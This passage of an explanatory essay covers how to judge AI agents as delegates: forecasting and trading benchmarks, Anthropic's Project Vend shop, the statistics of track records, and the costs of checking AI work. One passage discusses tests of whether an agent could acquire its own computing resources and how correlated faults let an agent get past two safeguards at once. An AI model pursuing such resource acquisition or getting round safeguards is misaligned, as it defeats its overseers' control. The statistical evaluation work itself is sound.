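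Some models did better than the odds, but by small margins. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of six models, scored 66.3%, a lead of two matches out of 104. Wang, Gui and colleagues call their comparison descriptive because the forecasts and odds covered different sets of matches and dated from different times. Varghese and colleagues used a weighted score that rises with the total probability an agent puts on its three predicted scorelines. The news agent's total was 0.386, compared with 0.359 for the odds. Dividing the scores by these totals would reverse the order, giving 2.76 for the agent and 2.88 for the odds.

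The models also did nearly as well as the odds partly because they usually made the same picks. The six models in Wang, Bian and colleagues' study picked the bookmaker's favorite in 86 to 90% of matches. Varghese and colleagues told their agents not to use odds, which makes the near tie in their study more impressive.

The agents made similar forecasts but had very different betting results. In Ding and colleagues' study, Grok made 10.3% on the money it staked, ChatGPT 8.0% and Gemini 3.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8, which bet against the favorite 58% of the time, lost 18.1%. Betting $100 on the favorite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any agent made, at a return of 10.0%. Favorites won more often than their odds implied in this tournament, so the profits of agents that backed them are weak evidence of skill.

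Rankings can also depend on the scoring. In *AI World Cup 2026* (2026), ten assistants predicted the entire tournament in advance, and the one with the most correct group-stage results came sixth overall because the knockout rounds dominated the total score.

### Why prices are hard to beat

Trading agents face the same difficulty as fund managers, because a market price already reflects what rivals know. An agent that correctly predicts a rise in a company's profits gains nothing if other investors have already pushed up the price.

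In Wang's study, stock prices reflected most of the effect of bad earnings news before the agents could trade. After such news, a stock fell 0.79% relative to the index fund over the next day when measured from the previous close, but only 0.08% when measured from the next morning's open, when the agents could first trade. The agents favored stocks with good news, but by then the news no longer helped. In 18 paired comparisons, removing every headline changed their returns by an average of only −0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to 2.7.

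Forecasts of storms or of a shop's milk sales don't lose their value this way. An agent's failure to beat a market price is therefore weak evidence that it would do badly at other work, and a model did beat the standard rule in Baek and colleagues' simulated test of inventory ordering. An agent that matched the odds without copying them would even show considerable knowledge. But knowledge already reflected in the price earns the saver nothing extra, and Sharpe's arithmetic implies that trading agents could not all beat the market, however capable they became.

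### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an agent that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, did the physical work.

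The shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into discounts and free items, and its steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that a nearby fridge had the same drink for free.

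The second phase, which Anthropic described in another report titled *Project Vend* (2025), went much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had upgraded the model to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and had given the agent better tools, so it could always see what it had paid for an item, check suppliers' websites and collect payment before placing an order.

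Anthropic considers adding procedures one of the most effective changes. The agent had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. The chief executive used the same model as the first agent and had many of the same weaknesses.

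The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the model, tools and procedures changed over the same months. The employees who were the shop's customers also grew tired of pressing the agent for discounts, which would have helped the shop even if the agent had stayed the same.

Nor does a profit show that the agent was worth using. The right default for an office snack shop is probably a fixed price list, with a standard markup, no discounts and a regular restocking order. Suppose such a shop sells 200 items a week at $3 each that cost $2, for a profit of $200. An agent keeps those sales and earns another $120 from special orders, but gives away $40 in discounts. The model costs $50 a week, and two hours of human help cost $60. The shop's profit is now

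200 + 120 − 40 − 50 − 60 = $170.

The agent runs a profitable shop, but it leaves the owner $30 a week worse off than the default would, even before counting rare serious errors. Neither of Anthropic's reports compares the agent with a price list.

The choice of default also depends on what the office wants from its shop. The agents found a supplier of Dutch chocolate milk and designed a T-shirt, which a price list can't do. If customers value that service, the agents should be compared with an employee who takes special orders for a few hours a week. They might do better than that employee because of the range of tasks they can handle, even if they price soda no better than a list does.

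In the second phase, the agents still needed people to approve purchases, stock the shelves and rescue them from bad agreements. In one case, the agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions for later delivery, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. To measure the agent's net advantage, the company could run one of its two San Francisco machines on a fixed list and the other with the agent, swap the two methods every few weeks, and count staff time at both.

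### How far the results apply to stronger models

Most of these tests used models well behind the best of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. These scores don't measure how well the model would trade or run a shop, but they are a good reason not to use GPT-5.4's betting losses to predict how GPT-6 Astra would do.

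Failures of execution are the least likely to persist in newer models. A stronger model should be less prone to forget its own staking formula or sell goods below cost. In KellyBench, only the two best models got through every run without losing everything. When Grady and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the checklist that experts used to grade strategies, its average loss shrank from 11.2% to 0.7%, although that figure comes from only three runs. Better methods helped, and newer models may find more of them unaided.

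The difficulty of beating prices is more likely to persist, because rivals can use the stronger models too. In June 2026, Barton and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, and two cheaper Qwen models make trading decisions in 416 situations recorded from the second fleet. The models' decisions were almost identical in quality, and their choices of what to trade were no better than chance. The test cost $203.61 with Fable 5 and $8.25 with the cheaper qwen3.7-plus, or about 49 cents and 2 cents per situation. At one decision an hour, an agent would cost about $4,300 a year with Fable 5 and $170 with qwen3.7-plus. On a $10,000 account, Fable 5 would have to add 43 percentage points to the annual return to cover its cost. However, each model saw only a fixed set of information, so the test gave Fable 5 little chance to benefit from doing better research.

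Robinhood customers can choose among three models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the most results correctly in one World Cup study but had the worst betting losses in another, so its forecasting skill was a poor guide to how it would use money. The other two, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, are newer than the OpenAI model in Wang's study, so its results can't establish whether either has any alpha.

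A field trial comparing an agent with a proper default would be more useful to a principal than another leaderboard. A firm could randomly assign some of its products to an agent and leave the rest with the old ordering rule, as Swedish researchers randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without AI support. Trading agents are cheaper to test. Wang's benchmark is open source, so a company that sells a newer model as a trader could test the model on the same three markets and publish its alpha.

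## How long a track record must be

A track record consists of the decisions an agent has made under known conditions and their outcomes. How long it must be depends mainly on how large the agent's advantage is compared with the random variation in its results. An investment record may need to cover decades, while an agent that makes dozens of small decisions a week can demonstrate its advantage within a year.

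### The basic rule

Suppose an agent beats its default by some average number of percentage points a year, and call the standard deviation of the yearly gap between them the noise. After n years, the standard error of the average gap is noise ÷ √n, so the t-statistic is advantage × √n ÷ noise. Setting this equal to 2, the conventional threshold, gives

years = (2 × noise ÷ advantage)².

With an advantage of 5 points and noise of 20 points, the track record must be (2 × 20 ÷ 5)² = 64 years long. Halving the advantage would quadruple the time.

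Subtracting the returns that come from the agent's exposures removes much of the noise, because the market's swings no longer count. In Wang's stock-market test, a typical run's yearly alpha had a standard error of 7.2 points. An agent with a true alpha of two points a year would need a track record of about 52 years, or (2 × 7.2 ÷ 2)², for that alpha to equal two standard errors.

Even these figures are too low for a reliable test. After 64 years, the first agent's t-statistic would be 2 on average, so it would fall below 2 by chance about half the time. The chance that a test detects a real advantage is called its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Reaching 80% means replacing the 2 in the rule with 2.8, which raises 64 years to 125 and 52 years to 102.

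Measuring returns more often hardly shortens the track record needed. An agent that holds one stock all year has made one decision, even if its owner checks the price every day. If a year has 250 trading days, the average daily advantage is 1/250 of the yearly one and the daily noise is 1/√250 of the yearly noise, so the t-statistic after a year is the same whether returns are measured daily or yearly.

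When the default is cash, advantage ÷ noise is the yearly Sharpe ratio, so the years needed are 4 ÷ (Sharpe ratio)². Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, calculates that a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years. One strategy in that study, which bought assets that had been rising, returned 55% from 2017 to 2025 with a ratio of 0.49, but its t-statistic after those nine years was only about 1.5. A portfolio with random weights returned 23% over the same period.

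### The minimum track record length

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, gave a more exact rule, which also accounts for returns that do not follow a normal distribution:

n = 1 + [1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²] × [z ÷ (SR − SR*)]².

- n is the number of returns needed, such as months.
- SR is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, so a yearly ratio has to be divided by √12 for monthly returns.
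- SR* is the ratio to beat, also per period.
- z is 1.645 for 95% confidence in a one-sided test, which looks only for an advantage.
- skew is the skewness, which is zero for a normal distribution and negative if the extreme results are mostly losses.
- kurt is the kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme results are more common.

For a yearly ratio of 0.5, SR is 0.5 ÷ √12 = 0.144. If returns are normal and SR* is zero, the first bracket is 1.01 and the second, squared, is 129.9. The record must therefore have 1 + 1.01 × 129.9 = 132 months, or 11 years. (The basic rule would give 16 years because it uses 2 instead of 1.645.)

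A ratio above zero only means that the agent beats cash. According to tables in López de Prado's *The Sharp Razor*, calculated from the formula, an agent with an observed yearly ratio of 1 needs 2.9 years to show that its true ratio is above zero, but 11.4 years to show that it is above 0.5. A saver whose default is an index fund needs the longer record.

Large losses lengthen the required record further. With a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78, it rises from 132 months to 148. In a more extreme example from López de Prado, a fund has a yearly ratio of 1.59 after two years, with a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2. If its returns were normal, 15 months would be enough, but it needs 35, so its two-year record is too short.

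The formula estimates skewness from past returns, so it can't account for a rare loss that hasn't happened yet. Suppose an agent gains half a point a month over cash, with noise of two points, but has a 1-in-100 chance each month of losing 50 points. Its true advantage is about zero. Until the loss occurs, its returns look normal and its monthly Sharpe ratio is about 0.25, so the formula requires a track record of 46 months. The agent has a 63% chance of getting through those 46 months without the loss.

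### Counting decisions instead of years

Say an office's existing procedure is known to handle 90% of invoices correctly, and an AI agent handles 93% correctly. A standard formula, which Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion* also uses, gives the number of independent decisions needed to tell them apart:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the default's success rate and p is the agent's. The 1.645 sets a one-sided 5% test and the 0.842 sets 80% power. With p₀ = 0.90 and p = 0.93, n is about 560. At 20 invoices a day, the office would have its answer in 28 working days.

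If the office did not know the 90% and had to measure it on other invoices, it would need about 1,070 invoices for each method. It would need fewer if both methods processed the same invoices. If the agent alone is right on 5% of them and the procedure alone is right on 2%, about 475 are enough.

The basic rule also works for decisions whose results are measured in money. The stock-ordering agent from the first example gains an average of $12 per order, with a standard deviation of $150, so its track record must cover (300 ÷ 12)² = 625 orders. At 1,000 orders a year, that takes seven and a half months.

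Small differences in performance still take many decisions to detect. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) used a cautious test to identify the best of several ways for an agent to recover from a failure. When the best option led by 40 percentage points, the test identified it 98% of the time with 128 runs of each option. When the lead was six points, the test almost never identified it, even with 512 runs of each. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, found that reaching the same verdict on two agents as the full benchmark took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate apps, but 90% in SWE-bench Verified, where they repair software.

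Investors can also score each trade separately. An account's total return depends on market movements, the amount of cash and a few large positions, as well as on the quality of each choice. Comparing every trade with the index fund over the same few days removes much of that noise and provides many more observations. Wang's 9,101 trades did 0.10% worse than the index fund on average over the next five days (95% interval −0.30% to 0.09%). An average gain above 0.09% per trade is therefore unlikely, whereas the total return of a single run could not rule out an alpha of ten points a year.

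Such scores, however, don't account for how much money is at stake in each decision. An agent can make good choices on average and still lose money by betting most when it is wrong, and a count of correct invoices gives a $10 mistake the same weight as a $10,000 one. Decisions made on the same day can also share a cause, so Wang grouped them when calculating the interval.

### The best of many trials

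A good record is much weaker evidence if someone picked it out because it was good. If N strategies have no skill, their Sharpe ratios after one year will be spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the average value of the best one:

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)).

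Here Z⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. Over y years, the expected best ratio is this figure divided by √y.

For 45 strategies, E[max] is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40 = 2.24. With five years of data, the best of them will have a ratio of about 1 (2.24 ÷ √5) by luck alone.

| Strategies without skill | Expected best Sharpe ratio after one year | Years of data that reduce it to 1 |
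|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 |

The formula assumes independent trials, so 100 slight variations on one strategy count as far fewer than 100.

An AI agent can run many trials before its owner sees any result. Gencay had GPT-4.1 design trading strategies and recorded 102 trials. On data from 2017 to 2021, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. From 2022 to 2025, its ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for the equal split.

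There was already reason for doubt in the earlier data. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposed comparing the winner's Sharpe ratio with the best one that luck would produce in that many trials, instead of with zero. In Gencay's study this benchmark was 1.21, and the winner beat it with only 86% confidence, short of the usual 95%. The benchmark can be far higher when the record is short. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of AI trading models with 545 trials and 139 test days, it was 0.26 per day, equivalent to about 4.1 a year.

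A saver who picks the top agent from a leaderboard has the same problem. Among 100 agents without skill, the leader after one year would have a ratio of about 2.5. The simplest solution is to choose an agent, set its old record aside and start a new one. The new record is a single trial, so it needs no correction for the number of agents on the leaderboard. (Counting trials does not correct a backtest that is faulty in other ways.)

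### Clean records and rare disasters

If each decision has a chance p of a serious error, the chance of n clean decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three. After 300 decisions without a serious error, the error rate could still be 1%. At that rate, the stock-ordering firm would see ten serious errors a year. At $2,000 each, they would cost $20,000, more than the agent's gross advantage of $12,000.

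The firm breaks even at two uncaught errors per 1,000 orders. To show that the true rate is lower, it would need about 1,500 orders without an uncaught error, which would take a year and a half. The firm whose agent could make a single $40,000 error has $3,000 a year left after paying for the agent and its oversight, so it breaks even if the yearly chance of that error is 7.5%. It would need 39 years without the error to show that the true chance is lower.

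Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 decisions if none fails and about 470 if one does. A lower standard of proof requires fewer decisions. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI control policies in simulation, needs only about 45 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

A clean record is evidence only about errors that someone would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. A firm that learns of wrong orders only when customers complain should likewise ask how thoroughly it has looked for its agent's errors.

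The record may also cover only part of what could go wrong. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task, such as acquiring its own computing resources. In one example, the agent fails all ten tries at each of four steps. The aim is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The results support that conclusion for up to 169 further tries if every failure makes the agent start over, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress after a failure.

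The calculation also fails if a hidden cause affects several steps at once. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each of two safeguards. If the chances are independent, it gets past both on its first try one time in 10,000. But if it gets past each safeguard exactly when a software fault is present, which happens 1% of the time, it gets past both one time in 100. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same 1% in either case.

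### Updates, copies and reruns

An AI agent can change overnight if its supplier replaces the underlying model, and its old record may no longer apply. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. Better average scores are therefore not enough reason to apply the old model's clean record to the new one.

If a model stays in use for only one year, the basic rule can detect only an alpha of at least 2 × 7.2 = 14.4 points. But the office with the invoices could detect an improvement from 90% to about 92.3% if it had 1,000 decisions to check before the next update.

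Updates are also relatively easy to test. An office can have the new model process 1,000 of last year's invoices overnight, which it couldn't ask of a new employee, and compare the results with the old model's. It should use invoices that neither model has seen.

Rerunning an agent over the same period is a limited substitute for a longer track record. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends repeating each task to measure how much an agent's results vary between runs. But repeating one year of the stock market does not show how the agent would do in other years. Suppose the 7.2 points of noise combine 6 points from the year's conditions and 4 from the model's randomness (6² + 4² ≈ 7.2²). Unlimited reruns would eliminate the 4 points but leave the 6, so detecting an alpha of two points would still take 36 years, down from 52.

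Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 100 copies do not provide 100 independent records. If the results of any two copies have a correlation of r, then N copies provide as much information as

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 copies are worth 4.8 independent agents, and no number of copies is worth more than five. When Gencay ran a smaller strategy search five times, all five runs settled on the same type of strategy and made money in the later period. That is closer to one success than to five.

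Conditions also change, such as a firm's customers and suppliers, so a record from three years ago may no longer be a good guide. Suppose a saver allows for this by giving last year's result full weight, the year before half as much, the year before that a quarter, and so on. Even with an endless record, this weighted average is only as precise as a plain average of three years, so a saver who needs 52 years of evidence could never collect it this way.

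### Masking

If an employee corrects the agent's errors and the firm saves only the corrected output, its record will show what the agent and the employee achieved together. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. In Azevedo's example, the agent's raw success rate is 0.667 and the checker catches 70% of its errors, so the success rate after correction is

0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90.

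The agent looks 35% better than its own record justifies. (The 0.667 is itself a cautious estimate. The agent's true rate is 0.80, but Azevedo's formula gradually discounts old evidence and treats the discounted part as showing no success. Treating it as neutral would give 0.75.)

The firm can use the 0.90 success rate with checking to decide whether to keep the agent and its checker, as long as it also counts the cost of checking. To decide whether to stop checking, it needs the agent's raw success rate of 0.667, because without checking, errors would rise from 100 to 333 per 1,000 decisions.

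Masking also means a firm takes longer to notice that an agent is getting worse. If the raw rate fell from 0.667 to 0.60, the corrected rate would fall only from 0.90 to 0.88. By the formula for yes-or-no decisions, a firm would need about 320 decisions to detect the drop in the raw record and about 1,470 in the corrected one.

In Azevedo's simulations, a policy that relied on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority. The simulations share the theory's assumptions, including a checker whose catch rate never changes, so they do not measure the size of the problem in real firms. But the remedy is easy, because a firm only has to save the agent's original output next to the correction. If employees check only some of the output, they should choose part of what they check at random, since suspicious-looking cases will contain more errors than usual.

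### Acting before the proof is complete

A principal who insists on statistical significance may wait for decades and give up a good agent's gains in the meantime. This is a fair objection, because an agent can be worth using long before anyone can prove it. Bayesian statistics offers a way to act on incomplete evidence. The principal starts with a prior, an estimate made before seeing the record, and adjusts it as results arrive:

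new estimate = prior mean + w × (observed average − prior mean),

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise² ÷ n).

The weight w is small when the record is short or noisy.

Suppose the stock-ordering firm is considering a new agent. After allowing for price, oversight and serious errors, it expects a net advantage of zero per order, with a standard deviation of $10. The noise in a single result has a standard deviation of $150. After a trial of 100 orders, w is 100 ÷ (100 + 225) = 0.31. The firm keeps the agent if the trial average is above zero and otherwise returns to its rule. The trial will rarely produce a significant result, since its standard error is $15. Even so, choosing after the trial is worth $2.21 per later order on average, or about $2,000 over the other 900 orders that year, which the firm would forgo if it waited for proof from elsewhere.

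For a saver, the same method can require more evidence than a significance test. Most active investors trail the market after costs, so a reasonable prior for a trading agent's yearly alpha might have a mean of −1 point and a standard deviation of 1.25 points. If the agent achieves an alpha of 10 points in its first year, w is only 0.03 and the new estimate is −0.7. After three such years, the t-statistic is 2.4, but the estimate is still slightly below zero and becomes positive only after the fourth. Learning the agent's true alpha immediately would be worth only about 0.15 points a year to this saver, or $30 on a $20,000 account, so the saver loses little by staying with the index fund.

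This method's weakness is that the prior can determine the answer. A more enthusiastic saver might start with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 3. If the agent's alpha in the first year is −10 points, this saver's estimate is still slightly positive. A principal should therefore base the prior on the results of similar agents, not on a vendor's hopes. The average alpha of −2.3 points in Wang's 91 runs is one possible starting point for a trading agent.

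Interpreting a significance test still requires a prior probability that the agent is skilled. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists treating a p-value as the probability that an agent has no skill as a common error. Suppose 10 of 100 agents are skilled and a one-sided 5% test has 80% power. About eight skilled agents and four or five unskilled ones will pass, so more than a third of the passing agents have no skill.

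A short trial is also weak evidence about rare errors, whatever the prior. After 100 orders without a serious error, the stock-ordering firm still could not rule out a serious-error rate of 3%. The firm can start delegating before it has proof, but it should limit how much any one order can cost.

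## The cost of oversight as a fee

If a firm starts delegating before it has proof, it has to keep watching the agent. The cost of watching is like a fund's fee, because the firm pays it whether or not the agent does well.

Suppose a saver spends 15 minutes a week watching a trading agent and values the time at $20 an hour. That comes to $260 a year, or 1.3% of a $20,000 account. If the saver could have worked during that time and invested the pay at 7%, the account would be about $10,700 larger after 20 years, with $5,200 of that coming from the pay itself. The cost compounds because the saver would have reinvested the gains, whereas a shop owner who spends each year's profit loses only the yearly amounts.

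Unlike a fund's fee, this cost doesn't grow with the account. On $200,000, the same 15 minutes a week costs 0.13% a year.

### Three agency costs

All three of Jensen and Meckling's agency costs appear in the net-advantage test. Monitoring is part of O. Bonding is the cost of assurances, such as outside audits or a promise to refund losses. An AI agent has no money of its own, so its supplier bears this cost, and customers pay for it through the agent's price, F. Residual loss is the value still lost despite monitoring and bonding. Ordinary decisions that are slightly worse than they could be reduce A, and serious errors that nobody catches make up L.

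*Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (Spinellis, 2026) gives an example of what happens without enough monitoring. Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings Bank, effectively controlled both the trading and the office that processed the trades, and nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him. In 1995 his concealed losses brought down the 230-year-old bank.

More monitoring isn't always better, because the principal wants the lowest total cost. The stock-ordering firm has a gross advantage of $12,000 a year and pays $2,000 for its agent. The agent makes four serious errors per 1,000 orders, each costing $2,000. Checking an order costs $6, and checks can catch half of these errors. Suppose the firm can also pick out the riskiest 100 orders, such as unusually large ones, and that these contain 80% of the serious errors.

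| Orders checked | Oversight cost | Expected loss from serious errors | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Riskiest 100 | $600 | $4,800 | $4,600 |
| All 1,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 | $0 |

The riskiest 100 orders contain an average of 3.2 serious errors a year. Checking them costs $600 and catches 1.6 of those errors, which saves $3,200. Checking the other 900 orders would cost $5,400 and save only $800.

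### Which decisions to check

Let p be the chance that a decision contains a serious error, d the chance that a check catches it, K the error's cost and C the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × K. With one, the principal pays C and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × K. The check is worthwhile when

C + p × (1 − d) × K < p × K,

which simplifies to

p × d × K > C.

For the riskiest 100 orders, the chance of a serious error is 3.2%, so a check is worth 0.032 × 0.5 × 2,000 = $32, well above its $6 cost. For the other 900, the chance is about 0.09% and a check is worth 89 cents. The firm should check any order with a chance of serious error above 6 ÷ (0.5 × 2,000) = 0.6%.

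The firm doesn't need a very good way of spotting risky orders. Checking 100 orders pays for itself if they contain more than 15% of the serious errors. But 100 orders chosen at random would contain only 10% of them, so checking those would lose money.

The rule treats a caught error as free to fix. If fixing one costs $200, K should be $1,800, the amount the firm saves by catching it. C should include any harm from delaying the order and from reviewers wrongly changing correct orders. For the riskiest orders, checking is worthwhile as long as these harms total less than $26 per check.

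The principal also has to decide how long to spend on each check. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, points out in Wilkins (2026), *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, that people usually know when something they are making is finished, but it is less obvious when to stop checking. People who are checking do not know whether there is an error to find.

Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes, if there is one, is 1 − e^(−V/m), where m is the average time to find it. Each extra minute is less likely to find the error than the last. The reviewer should stop when another minute would save less than a minute of later work, which gives

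V = m × ln(q ÷ q₀), with q₀ = m ÷ (K − R),

where q is the share of drafts with an error, R is the time to repair an error, and K is the time it costs if it escapes. If q is below q₀, checking isn't worthwhile at all.

With m = 5, R = 10 and K = 600 minutes, q₀ is 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, each draft is worth checking for about 12 minutes. If 1% do, each is worth checking for less than a minute. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, so a better AI system saves checking time but doesn't improve the final work until its error rate falls below 0.85%.

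In this model, an overconfident reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 10% saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, counting the extra errors.

### Fixed costs and costs per decision

The stock-ordering example counts only the cost of checks. A principal also has to write and update instructions, correct the errors that checks find, wait for reviews, and keep people who know enough to do them.

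Checking, correcting and waiting cost more as the agent makes more decisions, while instructions and expertise cost about the same regardless of the number. Suppose instructions and expertise cost the stock-ordering firm $3,000 a year. If the firm checks only the riskiest tenth of its orders, this fixed cost reduces its net advantage from $4,600 to $1,600.

Each order contributes $6.60, which is $12 minus 60 cents for checks and $4.80 for serious errors. The firm therefore needs $5,000 ÷ $6.60, or about 760, orders a year to cover its fixed costs, including the agent's price. A firm with 500 orders would lose $1,700 a year by using the agent, while one with 5,000 would gain $28,000.

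The loss of expertise is easy to overlook because it takes time to show. Boeing outsourced major sections of its 787 airliner to suppliers around the world, which weakened its ability to find and fix problems at their source. The program ran nearly three years late. Spinellis recommends that organizations keep enough expertise to specify the work, judge the result and replace the supplier.

Tate and Yang (2026) warn in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that if expert reviewers resign, their junior replacements may be more willing to trust AI output and approve it quickly. Faster approval would look like a saving at first, but it could miss so many errors that the checks would barely be worth doing. If the stock-ordering firm's new reviewer caught only 10% of serious errors, checking the riskiest 100 orders would cost $600 and save only $640.

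### Measured costs of checking AI work

Software development has the most evidence on how much work checking takes, though much of it concerns AI assistants that developers supervise closely. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They could use AI on a random selection of the tasks, and mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

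Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval, 2 to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. Screen recordings showed that they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup and 5 of waiting.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the original trial were 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits were 4% faster, but both intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. For this reason, 30 to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study.

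Newer field evidence suggests that AI has moved much of the work from writing code to reviewing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company had set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each developer completed.

| At the company | Before | By April 2026 |
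|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share of pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The load per reviewer roughly doubled. Pull requests written with AI also took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than the same developer's other pull requests of similar size, though the ones written with AI may have been harder in ways the data did not capture.

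The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, which could mean that many of the old reviews had been unnecessary. But reversals are a crude measure of quality, and He and colleagues could not see defects or service failures directly. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites less favorable data from the software analytics company Faros, covering 22,000 developers. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual productivity.

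Surveys confirm that people often skip checks. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and nearly all had accepted code that turned out to have a subtle bug. Two-thirds of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, according to *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025).

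When experts check everything, checking limits how much time AI can save. *GDPval* (2025) tested AI models on professional tasks and estimated the time needed to review their output and redo any failures. According to Lijo's analysis of its figures, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, about 90 times as fast as the expert. If every draft were perfect, the process with review would be at most 404 ÷ (109 + 4.5) = 3.6 times as fast. When failed drafts were redone from scratch, the estimated speedup was only 1.12 times.

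*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) compared recorded times on 220 of these tasks. Experts who used AI took about 23% less time than experts who did not, even counting the time spent prompting, monitoring, reviewing and correcting. So AI still saved time after checking, but far less than the models' speed would suggest.

### When human review lowers accuracy

A reviewer can also make decisions worse by overruling an AI system that was right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

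On average, the pairs of a person and an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. They did 0.54 worse when the AI was better alone, but 0.46 better when the person was. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems.

Two tasks from the same experiment show the difference:

| Accuracy | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
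| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This complicates oversight, because a principal has the most reason to delegate when the AI is better than the people available to review it.

Pairs also did worse on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, by 0.27 standard deviations. They did better by 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, but that gain was not statistically significant. Approving or rejecting an agent's action is closer to choosing among fixed options.

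*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the average loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, so the problem might have been fading. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI, still found a loss. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had tested the AI alone.

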